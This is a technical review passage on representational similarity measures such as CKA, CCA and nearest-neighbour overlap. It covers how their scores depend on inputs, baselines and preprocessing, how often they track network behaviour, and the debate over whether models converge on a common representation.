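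*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) computed CKA for all pairs of 64 trained vision models on each of 23 image datasets to measure how much CKA depends on the inputs. The values varied between datasets, especially for pairs with moderate similarity, but the relative order of the pairs was more consistent. Between two datasets, the similarities of the same model pairs had an average correlation of 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Agreement was weakest for unusual datasets, such as medical scans and aircraft images. The order was most consistent for pairs of self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels.

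These models had already finished training, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to checkpoints from a single run. If it does apply, a ranking of layers by stability would often hold on other inputs, but a fixed threshold, such as counting any CKA score above 0.9 as stable, would mean different things on different datasets.

### Trained and untrained networks

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows how much similarity exists without learning. Davari and colleagues compared three versions of a nine-layer convolutional network. One learned to classify CIFAR-10 images, one memorized random labels for the same images, and one kept its random starting weights. In the lower layers, the first network had high CKA with both of the others. But the filters, the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer slides across an image, looked very different across the three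 networks. Probes on the first two layers showed that the features were not equally useful for classifying the images. The conclusion was the same whether the networks started from the same random seed or different ones, so shared starting weights can't be the main reason for the high scores.

Kornblith and colleagues had reported the seemingly opposite result that networks trained on CIFAR-10 have similar lower layers to networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Similarity with untrained networks was much lower, and they concluded that these representations require training.

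The two findings are partly compatible. Davari and colleagues call the scores high in absolute terms, while Kornblith and colleagues call them low compared with the scores between trained networks. Both descriptions would fit if, for example, CKA were 0.7 between a trained and an untrained layer and 0.95 between two trained layers.

Sample size is unlikely to explain the rest of the difference. Davari and colleagues used an unbiased estimator, so their high scores aren't caused by too few inputs. If Kornblith and colleagues used the uncorrected formula, the bias would have raised their scores for untrained networks, not lowered them.

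Differences between the networks are a more likely cause. Davari and colleagues used filters of 7 by 7 pixels in the first two layers, batch normalization after every convolutional layer and as few as 16 filters per layer, while Kornblith and colleagues based their network on a different design. What the trained filters detect could also matter. Much of the variance among photographs comes from differences in overall brightness, which most random filters pass on. Edge-detecting filters remove these differences because their weights sum to about zero. Training would therefore lower CKA with an untrained network if it produced mostly edge detectors, but much less if many filters still passed brightness on. Neither group varied these settings one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

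A curve of similarity to the final checkpoint needs the score at step 0 as a baseline. If a lower layer's score starts at 0.80 and reaches 0.90 after 5% of training, most of that similarity was present before training began.

### Tokens, positions and texts

In language models, token identity alone can produce a high baseline similarity score. A transformer starts by looking up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. Within a checkpoint, every occurrence of "the" gets the same embedding, so the rows for "the" in the embedding layer's activation matrix are identical. Two checkpoints share this pattern even if their embeddings for the word are completely different.

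The formula for random layers shows how large this effect is. An embedding table works like a layer whose input has one dimension per token, with a 1 for the token that is present and 0 for the rest. If a set of texts contained 100 equally common tokens, these inputs would have a participation ratio of 99. Two unrelated random embedding tables with 768 dimensions would then have a CKA of 768/868, or 0.88, on any number of texts. Real token frequencies are far less even, but a few very common tokens can have a similar effect.

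CCA counts repeated tokens as extra data, although they add no new information. In the same example, the embeddings have a rank of 99 even if the texts contain 10,000 tokens, so all 99 canonical correlations are 1. With 2,000 distinct tokens, the mean squared correlation between unrelated embedding tables is still at least 0.38. The number of distinct tokens is therefore a better guide to the chance level at the embedding layer than the number of rows.

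Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the embedding remains part of it. The embedding should affect CKA most in the lower layers, before the other layers have added much. Keeping one row per distinct token would remove exact repetitions. Comparing only occurrences of a single word in different contexts would test whether two checkpoints respond to context in the same way, much as the dog images test distinctions within a category.

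Position can have the same effect as token identity. BERT and GPT-2 add a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so all tokens in the tenth position share a component. With 100 passages of 100 tokens, every position occurs 100 times, and two checkpoints can group rows by position in similar ways even if they represent the words differently. Pythia instead encodes position inside its attention layers. The massive activations at the first position are a separate, more extreme case.

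Averaging over the tokens of a text, known as pooling, gives more weight to what those tokens have in common. Suppose 5% of the variance comes from differences between texts, such as topic, and 95% from independent differences between tokens. Averaging over 100 tokens leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by 100, so differences between texts make up 84% of the remaining variance. A change in how a layer represents individual words in context could then barely affect the score. Pooling also turns 10,000 token rows into 100 text rows, which raises the score that unrelated representations would get by chance. Taking only the last token of each text avoids averaging, but if most texts end in a full stop, most rows will represent that same token.

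Mixing text domains affects CKA in the same way as mixing image categories. Computer code, English prose and Russian prose use different tokens, so even random embeddings separate them. Two checkpoints can therefore have a high CKA because both separate the domains, even if they represent the texts within each domain differently.

Cui and colleagues provide some evidence about text domains. They fine-tuned separate copies of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, in English, Spanish, Polish and Russian to judge how similar two sentences are. They expected the model to move further from its pre-trained state for languages less similar to English. They measured language similarity by how hard it was for a classifier to tell the languages apart. The rank correlation between language similarity and CKA with the pre-trained model was −0.36, contrary to their expectation, but rose to 0.92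 after they removed the input similarity.

Ordinary and corrected CKA ranked the same fine-tuned models quite differently, so a conclusion about which model had changed most would depend on whether the score was corrected for the similarity of the inputs. The test covered only four languages, and a model pre-trained on many languages doesn't necessarily change more for Russian than for Spanish.

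## Whether similarity scores follow what the network can do

A similarity score can stay high after a network's behaviour has changed, or fall while the behaviour stays the same. When researchers compare checkpoints, the first error makes a layer appear to settle too early, and the second makes it appear to settle too late. A network's function is the output it gives for every possible input. Nobody can check every input, so studies usually measure function by accuracy on a particular task or by the accuracy of a probe trained on one layer.

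### The same outputs from different representations

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, constructed pairs of networks that compute exactly the same function but have a CKA as close to zero as one likes. Start with a layer of two uncorrelated neurons that have equal variance. In network A, replace the first neuron with M copies of itself and divide its outgoing weights equally among them, so that the next layer receives the same signal as before. In network B, do this to the second neuron instead. The first neuron now counts M times in A's Gram matrix and once in B's, and the second counts once in A's and M times in B's. This gives

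$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{2M}{M^2+1}$$

The other two columns follow from the same construction.

| Copies (M) | CKA | Procrustes overlap | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

CCA is unaffected by copies of a neuron because they add no new directions to the representation. CKA and the Procrustes distance are sensitive to them because copying a neuron has the same effect on the Gram matrix as amplifying it.

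Strong noise can also lower CKA without affecting the output if later layers don't use it. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) compares a representation with a copy that has such noise spread over many dimensions. As the noise grows, CKA falls to about √(k/P) or less, where k is the number of dimensions in the original representation and P is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, CKA would fall to about 0.1 or less.

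Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom a network has in the simplest case, a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. Its output is

$$\hat y=W_2W_1x=(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x$$

for any invertible matrix Q. Choosing a different Q changes the hidden representation from W₁x to QW₁x but leaves the output as it was. In one example, Braun and colleagues chose weights that solved the task perfectly while the hidden activations formed the outline of an elephant. They also let networks wander at random among perfect solutions. A linear decoder trained on the hidden layer at the start soon failed, although the network's own output never changed.

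They compared representations by correlating their Gram matrices and by linear regression, not with CKA. The result also applies to linear CKA, which compares the same matrices after centering.

Braun and colleagues also identified two kinds of solution for which the training data completely determine the Gram matrix. Among networks that solve the task, one kind has the smallest possible weights, and the other has the smallest combined size of hidden activations and output weights. Two networks of the same kind can differ only by a rotation of the hidden layer, so their CKA is 1. Networks of different kinds generally have different Gram matrices, even when they compute the same function on the training data. CKA would therefore fall if a network moved from one kind to the other late in training, with no change in its answers on those data.

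The kind of solution that training favours is therefore important. Braun and colleagues proved that small random disturbances to the weights do the least damage when hidden activations and output weights are as small as possible. Neither resistance to input noise nor low error on new data narrows the choice of solution in this way. Braun and colleagues note that their results are compatible with the view that gradient descent itself tends towards low-norm solutions, but they don't analyse how a network reaches a solution.

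A nonlinear network's hidden activations can also change without changing its predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. Keeping the predicted digit is a weaker condition than keeping the exact output, but Braun and colleagues could also disrupt the Gram matrix without changing the output at all, for example by adding neurons with no outgoing weights.

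Yamins and Nayebi argue that hard tasks remove much of this freedom. They prove that, under certain conditions on the task, if two networks have no unnecessary neurons and their representations in two adjacent layers match up to a linear map, then their individual neurons also match. For such networks, a version of CKA that first removes copies, differences in scale and redundant features gives a score of 1. Ordinary CKA is not guaranteed to give this score, and large networks often have unnecessary neurons.

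### Different outputs from the same representation

If training changes only the layers above the one being compared, the compared layer stays the same and has a CKA of exactly 1, even though the network's answers may change completely. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves a version of this for pairs of tasks, which can have identical representations, and so a CKA of 1, but zero Fisher alignment in the output layer. Fisher information measures how sensitive a network's predictions are to each of its weights, so an alignment of zero means that the two tasks' sensitivities don't overlap. This alignment can't be calculated from CKA alone, because the same CKA value can occur with an alignment of 0 or 1.

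Centering can hide a change in the compared layer itself. If training only adds the same vector to the layer's activations for every input, all five measures give a perfect score. The shift still reaches the next layer and may change its output substantially. For two checkpoints of one run, subtracting one checkpoint's uncentered activations from the other's would show the shift.

A CKA close enough to 1 does guarantee that the centered activations are similar. Yamins and Nayebi prove a bound on the difference that remains after rotating and rescaling one representation to match the other. In the terms used here, with c for the CKA score and PR for the participation ratio of the representation being matched, it is

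$$\frac{\text{squared difference}}{\text{total variance}}\le\sqrt{\frac{2r(1-c)}{\mathrm{PR}}}$$

where r is at most the combined number of dimensions of the two layers. The bound is weak for layers with many dimensions but a low participation ratio. In the 501-direction layer above, replacing the 500 small directions leaves CKA at 0.998. With r = 1,000 and a participation ratio of 4.0, the bound permits a difference as large as the representation's own variance, and in this example the difference really is that large. To guarantee a difference of less than 10%, CKA would have to be above 0.99998.

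### Rank correlations with measured behaviour

These examples show that a score and a network's function can come apart, but not how often they do in networks that researchers have trained in the usual way. Ding and colleagues tested this with a benchmark that has four steps:

1. Collect representations that differ in a known respect, such as layer or random seed.
2. Take the representation with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference.
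3. For every other representation, record its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
4. Rank the representations by distance and by difference in accuracy, and correlate the two rankings.

The table gives Spearman rank correlations between distance and difference in accuracy. For CKA, the distance is 1 minus the score. A correlation of 1 means greater distance always goes with a greater difference in accuracy, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

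| What varies | Measure of function | CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and seed, BERT base | Probe: question answering (QNLI) | 0.876 | 0.763 | 0.862 |
| Layer and seed, BERT base | Probe: sentiment (SST-2) | 0.905 | 0.829 | 0.890 |
| Deleted components and seed, BERT base | Probe: sentiment (SST-2) | 0.751 | 0.870 | 0.860 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT base | Accuracy on HANS | 0.462 | 0.568 | 0.551 |
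| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds, BERT medium | Antonym stress test | 0.227 | 0.204 | 0.243 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds, BERT medium | Number stress test | 0.122 | 0.031 | 0.071 |
| Layer and seed, image networks | Probe: CIFAR-100 | 0.507 | – | 0.485 |
| Layer and seed, image networks | Probe: house numbers (SVHN) | 0.372 | – | 0.363 |
| Seed, image networks | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.041 | – | 0.060 |

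The image tests have no PWCCA results because the layers had more dimensions than there were inputs.

No measure is best in every test. CKA does slightly better than the Procrustes distance when the layer varies, but clearly worse when Ding and colleagues delete principal components, which is expected because CKA is insensitive to small components. PWCCA has the opposite pattern. The Procrustes distance is the best or close to the best in most of the tests.

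The HANS test comes closest to comparing similar networks that behave differently. It used 100 copies of one pre-trained BERT model, fine-tuned with different random seeds on MNLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary MNLI sentences. HANS contains sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shortcuts. In the pairs used here, the sentences share words, but the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

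Ding and colleagues computed the distances on ordinary MNLI sentences, not on HANS. The correlations of 0.46 to 0.57, averaged over the 12 layers, therefore show that when networks differ in a specific failure, the difference can appear in their activations on text that doesn't test for it. The differences between the three measures were statistically significant at most layers.

Every measure failed in the stress tests, which also used models fine-tuned on MNLI but tested them on sentence pairs that depend on antonyms or numbers. On the number test, the correlations weren't significant at most layers. Ding and colleagues suggest this may be because accuracy varied less between models here than on HANS, or because the models differed in both their pre-training and fine-tuning seeds, which may be harder to account for together. The correlations were also close to zero on images with added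 noise, changed contrast or other corruptions.

### What the correlations can establish

The benchmark can show that, for a given set of networks, one measure follows a given kind of accuracy better than another does. It can't supply a similarity score above which a layer's function is unchanged, because a rank correlation uses only the order of the distances and would stay the same if every distance were multiplied by ten.

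A low correlation also doesn't show whether the measure missed changes that affected accuracy or responded to changes that didn't. Some of the disagreement isn't an error, because two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, and a good measure should then find a distance between them. Ding and colleagues therefore expect correlations well below 1 on any single test, and look for a measure that does consistently well across many.

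A correlation of 0.9 on the layer tests is weak evidence that CKA can detect a small change in one layer between two checkpoints. Probe accuracy differs greatly between the lower and upper layers of BERT, so a measure that reflected little more than the distance between two layers could score well on these tests.

None of the benchmarks uses checkpoints from a single training run. Adding them would be too easy a test, because accuracy usually approaches its final value as the representation approaches its final state. Almost any measure would show a high rank correlation with accuracy, and so would the number of training steps left. A harder test would compare checkpoints from several runs at the same step, or check whether a sudden change in the score coincides with a sudden change in ability.

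### Training a network to produce a chosen CKA

Davari and colleagues tested directly how far CKA can change while performance stays almost the same. They worked with CKA maps, the heatmaps that show the CKA between every pair of layers in one network. Starting from a network already trained on CIFAR-10, they continued training it with a new objective:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}\big(f_{\text{old}}(X),f_{\text{new}}(X)\big)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\ln\cosh\big(M_{ij}-M^{\text{target}}_{ij}\big)$$

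The distillation term penalizes the new network for giving different outputs from the old one. The other term penalizes differences between a target map and the new network's CKA map M, which compares each pair of layers i and j. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. Davari and colleagues lowered λ whenever accuracy on validation images moved too far from the old network's and raised it otherwise.

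| Target for linear CKA | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| High between the first and last layers | 85.4% |
| High between all layers | 85.5% |
| Low between all layers | 85.4% |

Researchers could make the map of CKA scores between a network's layers resemble a Christmas tree, a carrot or a sword while keeping accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. In wide ResNet-34 networks, they removed the block structure that earlier work had linked to width, and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. CKA with a Gaussian kernel was about as easy to manipulate, although lowering it between all layers reduced accuracy to 84.3%.

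The displaced group of single-class images mentioned earlier appeared in the version trained for high CKA between all layers. The objective did not specify this solution.

A network's outputs can change even when its accuracy stays nearly the same. Networks with accuracies of 85.9% and 85.4% could disagree on as many as 28.7% of the test images if they never misclassified the same image. The distillation term makes such a large disagreement unlikely because it compares the outputs directly, but it was applied to the training images, not the test images.

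The experiment shows that networks can have almost any CKA map with nearly the same accuracy. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such networks, because the experiment added a term to the training objective that pushed the network towards the target map at each update. To show that similar distortions affect real studies, researchers have to find them in networks trained without that term, as Nguyen and colleagues did with dominant images. Davari and colleagues urge particular caution when the procedure that produced a model is unknown or uncontrolled, as with many downloadable models. Checkpoints from one documented run are less open to deliberate manipulation, but they can still contain outliers that arose naturally.

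The maps also compare layers within one network. The same kind of objective could target the CKA between a layer and the same layer earlier in training, but these results don't show how easily that score would change.

### High similarity on problems that models fail

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models with one another to test whether similar representations go with correct reasoning. The study used 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and 800 problems split equally among mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. For each problem, Usama and Chang recorded the activations at the last input token and whether the model answered correctly. Their main results are averages of linear CKA over all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models.

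CKA was higher on problems that most models got wrong. It averaged 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on the 224 problems that at least 10 solved. The share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common was also higher on the hard problems (0.645) than on the easy ones (0.584). Adding the two largest models left the gap in CKA about the same.

The subjects differed considerably:

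| Subject | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy problems |
|---|---|
| Science | +0.110 |
| Common misconceptions | +0.084 |
| Common sense | +0.007 |
| Mathematics | −0.122 |

Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics is an exception because it allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. They call this a post hoc explanation that needs independent testing. For the other subjects, they propose that hard problems spread a model's attention more evenly over the input, and that this makes models more alike. Difficulty correlated with the spread of attention in six models, but no experiment changed the attention to test whether CKA would change too.

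CKA was also higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same answer (0.906), although one would expect the opposite if CKA followed reasoning. It was 0.959 when both models were wrong and 0.897 when both were right.

The second comparison is less certain because the sizes of these answer groups varied from pair to pair. Usama and Chang's CKA formula has no correction for small samples. With a participation ratio of 25, unrelated isotropic representations would score about 0.11 on 200 problems but 0.33 on 50, so a group could have a higher CKA just because it is smaller. The hard and easy groups were of similar size, so group size explains little of the gap between them.

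Similarity between models also depended heavily on depth. Usama and Chang split each model at the layer where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The high scores therefore came from the earlier layers, which may mainly encode the problem.

Untrained models were more similar to one another than trained models were, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. This is consistent with the high baselines for random networks described earlier. The average for trained models is well below the values for both hard and easy problems, so the paper's CKA values come from different settings and are best compared only within one experiment.

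These results compare finished models from different developers. Two checkpoints of one run share their starting weights and tokenizer, and may behave differently from such pairs. Still, the results show that two models can have a CKA of 0.9 on problems they both fail. If a layer has a high CKA with its final state on problems that neither checkpoint can solve, it might have settled on an unhelpful representation.

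### Rare and narrow behaviours

Suppose a model learns a skill that affects only 0.1% of the tokens in a general text sample, such as converting dates between calendars. If the sample has 10,000 tokens, the skill affects ten of them. Suppose also that learning it gives those ten tokens completely unrelated activations of typical size, and that the other 9,990 stay as they were. An entry in the Gram matrix compares two tokens, so it survives only if both are unchanged. For a share ε of changed tokens,

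$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx(1-\varepsilon)^2$$

which is 0.998 here. Mean CCA and the Procrustes overlap would both be about 0.999. If the sample contained no dates at all, none of the scores would change, however much the model's handling of dates did.

CKA falls slowly as a model acquires more such skills. If a model acquired 50 of them after some checkpoint, each affecting a different 0.1% of the tokens, 5% of the tokens would have new activations and CKA with that checkpoint would still be 0.90. CKA can therefore plateau while the model continues to learn skills of this kind.

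A behaviour can also depend on one weak direction that varies across all inputs. In the 501-direction layer, replacing one of the small directions lowers CKA by about 0.000004, mean CCA by 0.002 and the Procrustes overlap by 0.001. The effect on the output depends on the next layer's weights, which none of these scores take into account. If those weights are large, a direction with 0.1% of the variance can determine which of two answers the network gives.

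*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026), citing earlier work, describes linear CKA as a measure of how well the best linear readouts of two representations agree on average over many possible decoding tasks. This helps to explain the results above, because an average can stay high even when one of those tasks fails completely. The paper therefore uses CKA to describe the overall geometry of a representation and warns against treating it as a direct proxy for equivalent task performance.

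The HANS result shows that narrow differences can still show up on general text. One possible reason is that a model relying on shared words does so on ordinary sentences too, where this strategy usually gives the right answer. Its activations would then differ throughout ordinary text. Skill with numbers may affect far fewer MNLI sentences, which would fit the near-zero correlations on the number test. Ding and colleagues did not test this explanation.

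To support a claim about a particular ability, the similarity score should therefore be computed on inputs that require that ability, separately from the score on general text. This takes more than a handful of inputs, because even debiased CKA varies considerably by chance when there are so few. A high score on such inputs still wouldn't show that later layers use the information in the same way. Usama and Chang found that a probe trained on one model could predict another model's correct answers with 66% accuracy, slightly above the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. But removing the directions that carried this information changed only 1.5% of predictions on the problems that every model had solved, and 5.5% on a larger set that at least ten models had solved.

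## Where the measures reach opposite conclusions

CKA and the CCA family often give conflicting results on whether networks of the same design learn similar representations when trained from different random seeds. CKA's results also conflict with those of measures based on nearest neighbours, which affects the claim that language and vision models become more alike as they improve.

### Networks trained from different seeds

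In Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test, described earlier, linear CKA almost always matched a layer to its counterpart in a convolutional network trained from a different seed. SVCCA with the unweighted mean correlation did so 9.9% of the time, no better than choosing one of the ten layers at random. The gap mostly disappeared in Transformer encoders, so the disagreement depends on the networks as well as the measures.

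Ding and colleagues found a similar conflict when they compared BERT models, averaging over five pairs. Under PWCCA, layer 7 differed more between models pre-trained from different seeds than it did from any other layer. Under CKA, the difference between seeds was smaller than the difference between layers three apart. Procrustes distance gave an intermediate result, in which the difference between layers exceeded the difference between seeds only when the layers were four or five apart.

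Both tests are based on the assumption that networks trained from different seeds should match. Ding and colleagues justified this by noting that such networks make highly correlated predictions on data like their training data, but warned that the intuition would need refining. Braun and colleagues constructed networks showing that hidden layers can differ even when predictions are similar.

Ding and colleagues' own HANS test weakens the presumption further, because PWCCA tracked the differences between fine-tuning seeds better than the other measures did. They concluded that some of the seed sensitivity that had looked like a fault in the layer comparison reflects real differences in function. But this result does not justify PWCCA's large distances between separately pre-trained models, because no measure did well in the stress tests, where the pre-training seed also varied.

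Seeds can also produce the reverse disagreement, where CKA separates the networks and CCA does not. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, studied a linear autoencoder, a network without nonlinearities that learns to reproduce its input. One matrix, E, produces the hidden layer and another, W, produces the output. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, the quantity

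$$C=EE^{\top}-W^{\top}W$$

never changes. The random starting weights fix it, and it continues to affect how far the hidden layer stretches each direction, however much data the network sees.

In one experiment, none of 48 pairs of runs trained by plain gradient descent reached a CKA of 0.99 at any finite sample size. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, runs reliably agreed when trained on at least 4,096 examples. At those sample sizes, the hidden layers of different runs spanned nearly the same subspace under every training procedure. CCA without truncation compares only these subspaces, so it would be close to 1 for all the procedures.

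Whether runs with different seeds should agree therefore depends on the training procedure and on what counts as agreement. The autoencoder result does not carry over directly to ordinary networks. When Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers with a linear output stage, weight decay again made runs agree, but several of their other predictions failed.

### Six tests, 24 measures

The assumption built into a single test can favour a particular measure. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares 24 measures on six tests, using 14 network designs and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two tests compare similarity with differences in behaviour between networks that vary only in their training seed. Three use groups of networks trained in deliberately different ways and check whether networks are more similar within a group than between groups. The last checks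 whether layers of one network become less similar the further apart they are.

The table gives results for BERT on film reviews, then for the image network ResNet-18. Jaccard similarity compares each input's nearest neighbours in the two representations. It divides the number of neighbours they share by the number of distinct neighbours in both sets combined.

| What the measure should detect | CKA | SVCCA | PWCCA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
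|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.08 / 0.29 | −0.33 / −0.02 | −0.14 / 0.21 | 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Difference in individual outputs | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.21 | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Share of random training labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| Reliance on a planted shortcut | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 0.55 | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
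| Amount of data augmentation | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.39 / 0.79 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.64 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. The other three give the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pair of networks from the same group ranks above every pair from different groups. Its chance level is the share of pairs from the same group, which would be 0.21 for four groups of five networks.

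No measure is best for text, images and graphs alike. Over all tests, linear CKA ranks first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity is the best choice for images, and the Procrustes distance ranks in the top half in all three domains. SVCCA doesn't stand out in any of them.

These results also complicate Ding and colleagues' evidence in favour of PWCCA. For BERT, PWCCA's correlation with output differences is −0.32, so the models it placed further apart tended to disagree less. However, Ding and colleagues averaged over all 12 layers and measured accuracy on HANS, while Klabunde and colleagues used the final hidden layer and ordinary film reviews. The results show at least that a measure can be sensitive to seeds without tracking differences in behaviour.

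Preprocessing can matter as much as the choice of measure. The benchmark includes two versions of the Procrustes distance, which differ only in whether both representations are first scaled to the same overall size. For GraphSAGE, a network that classifies the nodes of a graph, the correlation between the distance and output differences is 0.63 with this scaling and −0.18 without it.

All six tests rely on an assumption about which networks are really alike, and Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully control what a network learns. All but the layer-distance test use only the last hidden layer, so their rankings are weak guidance for the lower layers, which many claims of early stability are about.

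The choice of measure can change which layers look most alike. Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) compared the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B in *Semantic Convergence*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and paired the most correlated features of the two models. SVCCA on the paired features peaked at 0.73 in the middle layers. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two tables of pairwise dissimilarities, also peaked in the middle layers, but at only 0.22. The average correlation between paired features was highest in some of the lowest and highest layers. A threshold such as 0.5 would therefore separate SVCCA from RSA even though both favour the middle layers. No choice of threshold would make either agree with the average correlation, because it ranks the layers differently.

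### Global and local similarity

Linear CKA depends on the distances between all pairs of inputs, so it measures global similarity. Nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs lie closest to each other, so it measures local similarity. For n inputs, let N(i) be the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in each representation. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)\right|$$

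which is the average share of neighbours that the two representations have in common.

CKA can be high even when almost no nearest neighbours match. In the earlier example with ten image categories, CKA stays at 0.98 when training replaces every direction that distinguishes images within a category. With 1,000 images per category, each image's ten nearest neighbours after training still come from its own category, but they are a random selection from it, so nearest-neighbour overlap is only about 1%.

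The reverse can happen because neighbour sets depend only on the order of distances. Any function that stretches or compresses all distances without changing their order leaves every input's neighbours as they were, but can change CKA. Shi and colleagues prove that two training objectives can lead to such a pair of representations. Both objectives are contrastive, meaning that they pull related inputs together and push others apart. In a simplified model with a finite set of inputs, the squared distances D of the two learners approach the relation

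$$D_B=2\left(1-e^{-D_A/(2t)}\right)$$

as training data grow, where t is a setting called the temperature. The function always increases, so the two learners agree on every neighbour, but it flattens large distances. In their experiment, 94 of 96 pairs of learners agreed exactly on the order of all distances among eight test inputs after about 17 billion examples. Their distances remained different even with far more data.

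For very small t, all the squared distances in B are close to 2. B's centered Gram matrix is then almost the same as if the inputs were all equally far apart, and CKA falls to about

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}}{n-1}}$$

where PR is the participation ratio of A. With 1,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 25, CKA is 0.16 although mKNN is 1. This extreme case needs a layer of at least 999 neurons, because fewer dimensions can't hold 1,000 equally distant points.

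If CKA is exactly 1, distances in the two representations are proportional, so every point has the same nearest neighbours in both, leaving ties aside. The contrastive learners show that identical neighbours don't guarantee a CKA of 1. Once scores fall even slightly below 1, a high score on either measure no longer guarantees a high score on the other, as the category example shows.

The stretching explanation applies less well to real models. For 136 pairs of a vision model and a language model, Shi and colleagues fitted one model's squared distances from the other's, first with a straight line and then with any increasing function. The more flexible fit explained only about 0.04% more of the mismatch at mid depth and 0.12% more at the last layer. These models therefore differ mostly in which inputs they place closer together, rather than in how they scale a shared order of distances.

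### Calibrating claims of convergence

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks trained on different kinds of data converge towards a common representation as they become more capable. The evidence includes rising similarity between how language models represent captions and how vision models represent the matching pictures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* argues that model size inflates this rise, because wider layers have higher CKA by chance and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match.

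Its correction, called calibration, shuffles the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, recomputes the score many times, and takes a high percentile of the results, usually the 95th, as a threshold τ. For a score s with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

If a study reports the highest similarity over all pairs of layers, it has to take the maximum over all pairs for each shuffle too. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum would still favour deeper models.

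The paper applied this to 204 pairs of models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The paper concludes that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on a shared global layout, and calls this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. The models did not agree on distances, even among nearby inputs. The paper reports a lack of calibrated evidence for global convergence but does not claim to rule it out.

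Shi and colleagues dispute the conclusion about global similarity. Nearest-neighbour overlap has the same chance level for every pair of layers, k/(n−1), whereas CKA's chance level rises with the participation ratio. The layers with the highest participation ratios therefore tend to determine the threshold for the best CKA over all layers, even if other layers match better. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one scores 0.35 with a threshold of 0.25. Calibration reverses their order, giving the small model 0.22 and the larger one 0.13.

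Shi and colleagues tested this in four families of language models, measuring the rank correlation between CKA and model size:

| Family | Trend of the highest CKA | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1, 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA, 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

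Pythia kept its trend because its CKA grew faster with size than the threshold did. When Shi and colleagues compared layers at a fixed depth instead of searching for the best match, calibrated CKA still trended in the same direction in all four families. Calibration also barely affected the trend of debiased CKA. Global convergence therefore remains an open question, especially since the study included only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically significant trend.

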